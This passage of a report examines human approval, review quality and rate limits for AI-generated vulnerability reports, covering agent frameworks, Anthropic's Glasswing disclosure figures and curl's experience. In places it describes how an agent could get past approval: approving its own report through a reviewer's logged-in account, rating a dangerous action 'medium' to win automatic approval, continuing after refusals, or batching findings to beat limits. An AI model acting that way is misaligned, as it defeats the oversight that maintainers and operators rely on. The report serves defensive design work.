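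In payment law, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets a similar rule. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment is specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named payees. A batch of reports has no total to check, so each report needs its own hash.

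Software teams have the same problem with code review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code between the approval and the merge. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it. On branches that dismiss stale reviews, GitHub would also cancel an approval if the pull request's merge base changed afterward.

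The check has to cover every route to approval. TYPO3's *ADR-132* describes a gap that developers working with the content management system found in their own agent software. One interface compared a hash before accepting an approval. A second sent only the run's ID and a yes or no, so it could approve tool calls it had never displayed. The first interface also had a flaw, because it compared the hash before claiming the record, and the record could change between those two steps. The developers moved the hash calculation into one shared component. The hash covers only the pending tool calls because the transcript and counters change every round, and including them would void every approval.

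A report may no longer be worth sending even if its hash matches. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, says that approval covers content, targets, identity, time and preconditions, and "dies on drift or expiry". The sending process must therefore also check that the program is still open and the approval has not expired. It should accept each approval only once.

### Dreadnode's review screen

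In Dreadnode, a reviewer opens a finding and chooses where to submit it. The screen shows the payload, the destination, the connection name, which fields the reviewer can edit, and any warnings, such as one for an unverified finding. It also shows how many times the same finding has already been sent through the same action, which helps the reviewer spot a duplicate.

The reviewer can rewrite the report's title, impact and description, but can't replace the link Dreadnode adds, which points to the original finding. When a company files reports in its own program, an engineer can use this link to trace a claim to its source even if the reviewer has rewritten the text.

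The reviewer can submit a single finding from this screen. For a batch, the reviewer can select up to 50 entries, all for the same action, and Dreadnode displays every payload. After inspecting the payloads and making any edits, the reviewer continues to a confirmation screen that shows the final version of each one. Dreadnode then submits each entry separately, and one failure does not stop the others.

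The limit of 50 reports is generous, since reviewing that many properly would take 25 to 50 hours at Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes a report. The batch screen is convenient for sending reports that someone has already reviewed one by one, but it is a poor place to read them for the first time because a false report far down the list will get little attention.

Dreadnode describes the confirmation as the exact payload it sends and records. But according to its documentation, the software still converts the severity, drops invalid IDs, and combines the description, evidence and link into one field before the report reaches HackerOne. A reviewer could therefore approve a payload with a weakness ID that is missing from the report HackerOne receives. A stricter system would make these changes before the preview, so the reviewer sees the final report.

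Dreadnode keeps the payload and the name of the person who submitted it, even if the attempt fails. Organization owners can look up submissions from every project.

### Approval inside agent frameworks

Developers can also add approval with the software they use to build the agent. The main options differ in what they pause and in who holds the credential:

| System | What waits for a person | Where the sending credential normally is | If nobody answers |
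|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Nothing, unless the application asks | The MCP server | The application decides |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The agent's run | With the developer's tool code | The run stays paused |
| LangGraph | The agent's run | With the developer's tool code | The run stays paused |
| Elastic Workflows | A workflow that has already collected the agent's analysis | A connector that the workflow uses | The workflow waits, unless the operator sets a timeout |
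| Dreadnode | The staged finding | The saved connection | The finding stays in the queue |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling the server and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. Its central advice, to keep a person in the loop, has not changed in wording since the 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024), but the 2026 version makes long pauses easier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server can now end its response with a request for input, and the client calls again once it has the answer. A HackerOne server could use this to ask for approval, but the answer comes from the agent's application, so the server can't tell whether a person gave it.

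In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the toolkit then pauses the run when the model calls that tool. The application can save the paused run, show the call to a person and resume later, when the tool runs with the original arguments. A reviewer can also approve the same tool for the rest of the run. If they did this for a submit tool, the agent could submit every later report in that run without further approval. The saved run also includes the application's context, so that context should not contain the HackerOne token.

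LangGraph, from the company LangChain, gives the reviewer more choices: approve, edit, reject or reply. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* is frank about several hazards:

- A developer can write a rule that decides which calls need approval. The rule runs again on resuming, and if it no longer asks for approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a rule might exempt programs on a trusted list. If someone adds a program to the list while a report to it is waiting, LangGraph could send a report that the reviewer had rejected.
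- If a reviewer answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those again runs the tools twice.
- A large edit may lead the model to reconsider and call the tool several times.

LangChain also warns that when a run resumes, the paused step restarts from its beginning. If that step uses a language model to write the report, the new text may differ from what the reviewer read. The developer should save the finished payload in an earlier step.

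These frameworks are useful, but by themselves they only pause the agent. The tool still runs in the developer's application, where any other code with access to the token can send a report without approval. Rejecting a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes an interviewee who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue with another approach. It is safer for the agent's submit tool only to stage a report, so that the process holding the token can then get the approval directly from the review system.

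### Who may approve

HackerOne requires a human expert to investigate and confirm each finding, so the reviewer needs the skill and time to reproduce the flaw. The reviewer also needs authority to speak for the firm. If the agent can use the reviewer's account, for example through a browser logged in to the review system, it can bypass the reviewer and approve its own report.

The agent shouldn't choose which reports need approval, either. GNAT, a security platform whose agents can trigger responses to incidents, gives each action one of four impact levels and requires human approval for the top two. But according to GNAT's *ADR-0046 — Human-in-the-Loop Gateway* (2026), the agent sets the level itself, so an agent that rated a dangerous action "medium" would get automatic approval. GNAT rightly gives trusted agents no exemption, because an agent with trusted code can still take a risky action.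 The simplest rule for external security reports is to require approval for every one.

A second approver is worth the delay when a mistake would be especially harmful, such as when a report contains a working exploit for a severe flaw, is the first sent to an unfamiliar recipient, or has to include personal data as evidence. A second person should also check the report when the reviewer has rewritten much of it, since the reviewer is then partly checking their own work.

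The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two working independently. If each catches 70% of invalid drafts, two independent reviewers would catch 91%. But if the second sees the first's approval and trusts it, the combined rate may stay close to 70%. The second reviewer should therefore record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's. Two reviewers also reject more reports of real flaws. If each wrongly rejects 5% of valid drafts, and either can stop a report, together they reject almost 10%.

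### When nobody answers

The systems differ in how long they wait for approval. GNAT rejects a request after an hour by default, while an example in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* allows seven days. The input step in Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* has no default timeout, although the operator can set a time limit on the whole workflow. Elastic warns developers not to "convert silence into approval", and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises that cybersecurity actions should fail closed, meaning the action is not carried out if the review times out.

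Blocking a security report when approval times out is the right default because a firm can send a delayed report later but can't recall one it should not have sent. Delay is still risky, since attackers may find the same flaw, so a timeout should also alert another reviewer.

The timer has to work without the agent. GNAT checks the time only when the agent asks whether a decision has arrived, so a request never expires if the agent stops asking. The published code also checks the time only for pending requests, so it would accept an approval that arrived after five hours if the agent had not asked in the meantime. GNAT's designers acknowledge the need for a separate timer but postponed that work.

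A manufacturer with a legal reporting deadline has to set the approval timeout by working backward from that deadline, with alerts to more senior people as the hours pass. Suppose it learns at 6 p.m. on Friday that attackers are exploiting its product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it owes an early warning by 6 p.m. on Saturday. A one-hour timeout would reject the draft at 7 p.m. on Friday, with 23 hours left, while a seven-day timeout would expire six days after the deadline.

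An organization can also approve some of the work in advance. A named person could authorize a short notice with fixed wording and no exploit details, which the system may send only to the official reporting platform. If an authorized person has confirmed the exploitation but nobody has completed the fuller review, the system could send this notice shortly before the deadline. The notice would still depend on two human decisions, the advance authorization and the confirmation, so the system would not be treating a lack of response as approval. The exception should not cover bounty reports, which have no legal deadline even when a program prefers speed.

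For emergencies in general, UT Austin's slides recommend stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterward. With those safeguards, a manufacturer that normally requires two approvers could let one on-call manager approve alone in an emergency.

### What a reviewer adds

A simple formula shows how much the quality of review matters. Let *v* be the share of staged drafts that are valid, *c* the share of invalid drafts the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of valid drafts the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

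valid share of reports sent = *v*(1 − *r*) / [*v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*)]

In *Human-in-the-Loop*, Nnorukam (2025) describes building a bug-hunting system in which about 40% of findings were still false after automatic validation, so 0.6 is a plausible value for *v*. The other values here are illustrative.

Of 100 such drafts, 60 are valid and 40 are invalid. If *r* is 0.05, the reviewer releases 57 of the valid drafts. A careful reviewer with *c* at 0.9 also releases 4 invalid ones, so 57 of the 61 released reports, or 93%, are valid. A careless reviewer with *c* at 0.3 releases 28 invalid ones, so 57 of 85, or 67%, are valid, which is barely better than the 60% from sending every draft.

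The quality of the drafts matters just as much:

| Valid drafts before review | Valid reports sent, careful reviewer (*c* = 0.9) | Valid reports sent, careless reviewer (*c* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 31% |
| 60% | 93% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

The careless reviewer does almost as well when 90% of the drafts are valid as the careful reviewer does when 60% are. An operator who doubts that reviewers are paying attention can therefore gain a lot by improving the automatic checks.

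The formula is a poor measure of how many real flaws never reach the vendor. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejected 30% of valid drafts instead of 5%, the share of sent reports that are valid would fall only from 93% to 91%, but the firm would fail to report 18 of 60 real flaws instead of 3.

Nnorukam never automates submission and says that programs accept more than 80% of the reports, but gives no counts. If acceptance means validity and *r* is 0.05, an 80% rate implies that the review catches about 64% of the invalid drafts. One weakness is that the system, as described, formats the report between approval and submission, so the reviewer needs to see it again after formatting.

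### Evidence on habitual approval

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Most of the requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can approve or block commands in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

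The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than people working on their own systems. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier. Even so, people could do much better than 13.6% in real work and still miss most of the danger. If a reviewer of security reports caught 5% of invalid drafts and wrongly rejected 5% of valid ones, the share of valid reports would stay the same.

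People seem to review larger pieces of work more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A finished security report is more like a plan than a command, which gives some reason to hope that people will review it carefully too. But users may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

Reviewers' attention can still decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least 10 such changes. The study sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience with these changes. From the least experienced tenth to the most experienced, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22%. Approval of human-written changes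 in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Their strongest evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. Better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about changes that need no correction. The study shows that reviewers changed their behavior, but not that they missed more mistakes.

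Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do, typically because it showed a command but not its effects. A request to submit a HackerOne draft that shows only the draft's ID has the same defect.

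### Keeping reviewers attentive

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment where it can act freely, cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The sandbox protects only if it is configured correctly. An agent that looks for vulnerabilities could also read code, run tests on a disposable machine and write drafts without approval, so that the reviewer only has to check reports that are ready to submit. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly uses automatic approval for all his coding but switches it off for work that involves other teams.

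Replacing the reviewer with a classifier would go too far. Anthropic's classifier looks for dangerous actions, and it once stopped an internal agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site, but it doesn't determine whether a vulnerability exists. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Elastic would remove human approval only for narrow, proven actions that the operator can roll back, which excludes submitting a security report.

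The order of information on the screen matters too. Elastic lists five questions that an approval request should answer. For the invoice report, the answers might be:

1. What am I deciding? Whether to send this report to the invoice company's program.
2. What evidence supports it? The first test account received a random number that existed only in the second account's invoice.
3. What are the target and the details? The program, the sending account, a medium severity and two attachments.
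4. What will happen? The company's triagers will read the report, and the firm can't fully retract it.
5. What if I decline or do nothing? The report will expire in five days, and the company will not hear about the flaw.

The reviewer should see the agent's own account after this. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and found that the classifier was less accurate when it saw both the explanations and tool results. People may be just as easy to persuade. The reviewer could also choose a severity before seeing the agent's rating.

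An operator can test whether a new layout helps by comparing review screens that show the same facts in different arrangements. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses this design for two of its four screens. Any difference in people's decisions between those two would come from the arrangement.

Seeded reports are the most direct measure of the reviewer's attention. The operator occasionally adds a false report to the queue, such as the invented SQL injection with its fabricated response, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. The sending process must be able to identify seeded reports and refuse to send them. If the reviewer caught 14 of 20, the catch rate would be 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Reviewing those 20 would take 10 to 20 hours at Elastic's pace. Seeded reports must also be as convincing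 as real mistakes, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

Sampling takes less work because it uses reports already in the queue. A second person rechecks a random selection of decisions, including rejections, which recipients never see. If the firm holds the sampled approvals until the second check is complete, it can also stop a bad report before it is sent.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates change, and checking long runs of approvals, though they did not test these measures. Long runs can help identify careless reviewers when many drafts are invalid. With 60% of drafts valid, as above, the careful reviewer approves 61% of drafts and has less than a 1% chance of approving any given ten in a row, while the careless one approves 85% and has about a 20% chance. If nearly all the drafts are valid, however, long runs are normal, so a run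 is only a reason to recheck a few of the reports. The operator should not set a quota for rejections, because it would push reviewers to turn down real flaws.

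## Human review at scale in published disclosure programs

A small firm can manage with a few careful reviewers, but Anthropic's models produce suspected vulnerabilities faster than people can check them. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026. It publishes running totals for each stage between a model's finding and a maintainer's patch, so readers can work out how much human review slows the process and reduces coverage.

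The scanning is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April to help organizations find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products.

### From candidate to private notice

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual route:

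1. A Claude model produces a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked.
2. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity.
3. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report.
4. The maintainers receive the report privately. Anthropic's dashboard counts the finding as "disclosed" at this point, although the public knows nothing about it yet.
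5. Anthropic publishes the details after a set period.

Anthropic sends some findings directly to maintainers, skipping the second and third steps, including the independent check. In some cases, it does this because the maintainers asked for all findings.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding, and that Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI. Before sending a large number of findings to one project, Anthropic contacts the maintainers and tries to agree on "a pace the maintainer can sustain". This pacing does not apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

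The policy also sets publication deadlines. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. Anthropic aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible but sets no limit on how long a finding may wait for review. A severe flaw may therefore wait months in Anthropic's queue before maintainers hear of it, and they will then have 30 days to fix it instead of 90.

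### The dashboard in May and November

Coopersmith (2026) copied the May 22 headline figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives more of the May 22 figures. The November 2 figures, from 164 days later, come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
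|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported without the independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 | 2 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
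| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

By November the firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They would have had to work more than three times as fast to keep up with new ones. Maintainers received 63% of their reports without the independent check, although the policy says that reports generally go through it.

Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". Its figures point to a second bottleneck just behind it, because the firms confirmed 26 findings a day while only 9 reviewed reports a day went out. Subtracting one stage from the next gives the size of each queue:

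| Where findings were waiting | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewed by a firm nor sent directly | 19,990 | 28,365 |
| Confirmed valid but not reported after review | 1,259 | 4,147 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

These are estimates. The first row assumes that no finding took both routes, and the second includes some duplicates that need no report. But all three queues grew, and the two later ones roughly tripled.

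The figure of 21 reports a day is probably too low because it leaves out many reports that maintainers still had to deal with. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting them in November after finding that they duplicated others it had sent.

The patch count is also too low, by an unknown amount. Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers have also had little time to fix the flaws in recent reports. Even if the real number of patches were three times the count, the queue of unpatched reports would have grown by about 12 a day.

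Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November. The drop could mean that maintainers were overloaded or that many reports were new. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

### What the outside reviewers change

By November, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, up from 90.8% in May. Anthropic calls this the true positive rate. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers normally can't reach the affected code. The rate is therefore higher than the share of reports that maintainers would want.

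On this measure, the reviewers rejected 367 of 6,376 findings. By the precision formula for the approval step, even a perfect reviewer could raise the valid share by only about six percentage points. It would be hard to justify delaying tens of thousands of candidates for review just to remove false findings.

Reviewers lowered severity ratings about three times as often as they rejected findings. By May 22, they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, lowered the ratings of 493 that were real but less serious, and rejected 165 as invalid.

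Maintainers are stricter still about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Glasswing since its launch.

Since October 26, curl has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity reports as public GitHub issues and has kept only high and critical ones private on HackerOne, according to Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg considers the risk small because reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity. An agent system that turns a missing severity into "none", as Dreadnode's does, could understate a serious flaw and publish a working exploit.

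Reviewers also seem to catch duplicates. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The November dashboard shows 3,225 direct reports, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures cover the same kind of report, maintainers received more than 1,500 that Anthropic no longer counts. The total for reviewed reports did not fall.

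### What curl received without review

In October, Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports as a regular service. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites the shortage of human reviewers as a reason. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track for important projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports. Projects that enroll receive findings as soon as the scan produces them.

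Anthropic publishes the number of unreviewed reports it sends, but not how many of them maintainers accept. The most detailed results come from a recipient, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October, and on November 5 a single automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The curl team assessed the 45 as follows:

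| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The model had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, which is close to the share the outside firms confirm. The 11% figure is low mostly because of how curl distinguishes vulnerabilities from other bugs, and only slightly because of false findings. A firm that reviewed the same reports by Anthropic's definition might have passed many of the 36 ordinary bugs. To spare curl the work of reviewing those bugs, a reviewer would have to apply curl's definition of a vulnerability.

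The sample is small and unusual. The scanner had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, while the outside firms focus on findings rated high or critical. curl had also just raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. With only 45 reports, chance alone could explain the gap between the sample's 11% and the 15 or 16% of reports that curl was confirming in April.

The sender delivered all the reports at once. Stenberg turned the files into separate GitHub issues, with some scripting and much manual work, and spread them over several days to avoid swamping the team. The maintainers then worked "fiercely" to reach a first verdict on each one. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to study an overlong report and write the fix. On November 18, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

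curl had agreed to all this. But in October, before it enrolled, Stenberg had described the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, which is hardly the kind of project Anthropic says the service is for. Consent is a poor test of capacity, especially when a maintainer expects the reports to come anyway. Stenberg assumed that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people with AI tools would have found and reported the same flaws. He is now considering whether to stay in the program if the findings remain so minor.

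The same tool has also produced one of the most valuable reports curl has received. Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find and report a high-severity flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads, which could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. Stenberg praised the report and its reproducible test environment, which the maintainers could run themselves.

### Is it better to send findings sooner?

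In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate vulnerabilities. Garrity argued that in that time other researchers would find many of the same flaws, and attackers might exploit some before Anthropic reported them.

By November 2, Anthropic's backlog had grown to 32,879 unreported candidates. At 21 reports a day, sending them all would take just over four years, even if the models found nothing new. Not every candidate deserves a report, but more than 90% of those that people have checked were real.

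There is some evidence that others find and fix some flaws before Anthropic reports them. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, roughly one in eleven of the 202 fixed findings listed at the time. Garrity also describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

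The criticism based on duplicates is weaker. In its public ledger, Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate if it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and as withdrawn if someone outside had already reported the flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,670 duplicates in the ledger, up from 2 in September, and treats the increase as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. Flaws that others reported first would instead be among the 419 withdrawn entries, which also include other kinds of correction.

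VulnCheck reports 217 fixes, the count in the ledger, but the dashboard shows 629. Anthropic does not explain the difference. VulnCheck's own search found 442 published CVE records that credit Anthropic, so 217 is probably far too low.

VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of those 442 flaws. That is reassuring about the flaws Anthropic has reported, but it is weak evidence about the ones still in the queue. If an attacker exploited one of those before Anthropic reported it, nobody outside Anthropic would know that its model had already found it.

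The usual reply to Garrity is that sending unreviewed findings would only move the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck makes the same point in its November article, which criticizes OSS Scanner for sending them. curl's experience and the patch figures both support this reply. At the recent rate of known patches, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws already reported to them. If Anthropic sent the other 28,365 candidates now, most would wait in the maintainers' queues instead of Anthropic's.

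The reply doesn't work for findings that reviewers have already confirmed. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported. Maintainers would not have to repeat the checking, and attackers would most want to find these flaws. Delaying these reports is much harder to defend than delaying unreviewed candidates that the model rates as low severity. A sender with too many findings should report confirmed severe flaws first and offer the rest only to projects with time to read them.

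### Review at other organizations

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report of a flaw that an automated system found, checking its accuracy, reproducibility and quality. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. OpenAI prefers to send reports to a vendor's security address or through GitHub's private reporting, avoids public issue trackers by default, and generally does not take part in bug bounties.

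The policy makes no exception for maintainers who want unreviewed findings and includes no commitment to agree on a pace with them. It allows more time than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company leaves publication dates open by default because more complex bugs may take longer to fix. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. Neither document gives figures for how many findings are waiting or how many the engineers reject, so nobody can compare the results of OpenAI's review with those of Anthropic's.

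When XBOW reports through HackerOne, its deterministic tests come on top of the human confirmation that the platform requires.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Each project received about 16 reports on average, roughly a third of the number curl received in one email.

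## Limiting how many reports are sent

Ten reports in one day can be more than a small team can read, even if all of them are valid. Most systems that accept reports have a rate limit, but it usually protects the server and does little for the people who read the reports.

HackerOne allows 25 write requests per 20 seconds through its API for researchers. At that rate, an agent using one account could file 108,000 reports in a day, and it would take about ten and a half hours to match the 46,947 reports that the whole platform received in March 2026. Reading just 20 seconds' worth of these reports would take 12.5 to 25 hours, based on Elastic's figure of 30 to 60 minutes per report. HackerOne limits lookups of a program's scope even more strictly, to 50 requests a minute, and explains that such limits protect its backend services.

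A limit that protects readers has to work in days and weeks, and the sender usually has to set it.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose the small firm has many approved reports for one open-source project and sends the first three at noon on July 1. The kind of limit determines when it can send the fourth.

A rolling window caps the number of reports sent in any period of a given length. If the cap is three in seven days, the sending process counts the reports it sent in the past seven days and holds the next one if the count has reached three. If three reports are sent at noon on July 1, the fourth waits until noon on July 8, when the first three drop out of the count. Counting by calendar week would be weaker, because it would allow three reports late on Sunday and three more on Monday morning.

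A token bucket is a counter that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each report uses one token, and a report waits if there are none left. (These tokens are just a count and have nothing to do with API tokens.) The capacity sets the largest burst and the refill rate sets the long-run average, so the most a sender can send in *t* days is:

capacity + refill rate × *t*

With a capacity of three and one new token every two days, the firm can send its fourth report on July 3. It can send at most 3 + 0.5 × 14 = 10 reports in the first two weeks. A capacity of one would keep the same long-run average but prevent bursts.

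An open-report cap limits how many reports can be open at once. If the cap is three, the fourth report waits until the recipient has finished with one of the first three, whether that takes an hour or two months.

The difference matters most when the recipient falls behind. The last column below shows what the firm could send if the maintainers were away and closed nothing all month:

| Method | Setting | Earliest fourth report | Most reports sent by July 31 |
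|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 3 in any 7 days | July 8 | 15 |
| Token bucket | Capacity 3, one token every 2 days | July 3 | 18 |
| Open-report cap | 3 open at once | When the maintainers close one | 3 |

An open-report cap does little to limit obvious junk, though, because rejecting a report also frees a place. If triagers rejected every report within an hour, a cap of three would let the agent send 24 in an eight-hour day. A sender can avoid this by combining the cap with a token bucket or a rolling window.

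The sender also has to decide when a report stops counting as open. If reading reports is the bottleneck, a report can stop counting once the recipient has confirmed or rejected it, but if designing patches is the bottleneck, it should count until the fix is ready.

### What a recipient can absorb

Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, helps a sender choose the numbers:

reports waiting = arrival rate × average handling time

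Handling time here means the time from a report's arrival until the recipient finishes work on it, including time in the queue. Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript outside a browser, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, or about one a day. Its security team said this was more than it could handle. At that rate, about ten reports would be open at any time if the average handling time were ten days, and about 21 if it were three weeks.

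Turning the formula around gives a sending rate. Suppose a project's maintainers want no more than eight reports waiting and take two weeks on average to deal with each one:

1. The project can accept 8 ÷ 2 = 4 reports a week from everyone.
2. Other people already send about three a week.
3. That leaves one a week for the firm.
4. At that rate, the firm will have about 1 × 2 = 2 reports open on average.

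The firm could therefore use a token bucket that refills once a week, with an open-report cap of two.

The formula works only if the queue is stable, so the firm must also check that the volunteer maintainers have enough time. Four reports a week take two to four hours to read at Elastic's pace. If the maintainers have only 90 minutes a week, the queue will keep growing, and the two-week average will soon be out of date. The firm should recalculate the rate as its reports come back.

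A sender can estimate the handling time from its own past reports or ask the recipient. With a new recipient, it can send one report and wait for a verdict before sending another.

### Limits in the sending tools

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an agent create at most one issue per run by default, according to GitHub, but the operator can raise the limit. Because the limit applies to each run, a workflow that runs every hour could still create 24 issues a day at the default setting. Some other outputs have no maximum by default, including code scanning alerts, which stay in the workflow's own repository.

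Limiting the number of issues doesn't limit the number of findings. An issue can hold 65,000 characters, and one of GitHub's sample commands puts two findings in the same issue. An optional setting drops issues with matching or nearly matching titles, which helps when an agent repeats itself, unless it rewords the title.

Dreadnode accepts up to 60 attempts per connection in a rolling 60-second window, or 86,400 a day. Failed attempts count too, which makes sense for a limit that protects a server, since they also use its resources. For bulk submissions to HackerOne, Dreadnode also sends the reports one at a time to stay below HackerOne's own limit. Requiring a person to approve each batch restricts submissions much more than either rate limit.

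Neither tool sets a weekly limit on reports to each recipient, so an operator who wants one has to build it into the process that sends the reports.

### Counting the right thing

That process should count reports rather than requests, because the two numbers can differ. Filing one report through HackerOne's draft interface takes at least two requests, and more if there are attachments, but the single email curl received from Anthropic's scanner held 68 findings. Vulners' *HackerOne* describes a past flaw that let an attacker exceed an intended limit of 500 reports by batching queries.

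Each report should cover one underlying flaw. Otherwise an agent could stay within its limit by combining unrelated findings into one report. Several symptoms of the same coding mistake belong together, since the maintainers will probably fix them with one change.

Reports also have to be counted per recipient, because five agents limited to two reports a week each can send ten a week to the same maintainer. One volunteer may maintain several repositories, and one company team may read reports for several programs, so destinations with the same readers should share a limit.

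So all the agents need to share one counter, which they can't change and which keeps its value after a restart. The sending process should reserve a place under the limit before it sends each report. If it instead checks the count before sending and updates it afterward, two reports ready at the same moment could both take the last place.

### HackerOne's limits on unproven researchers

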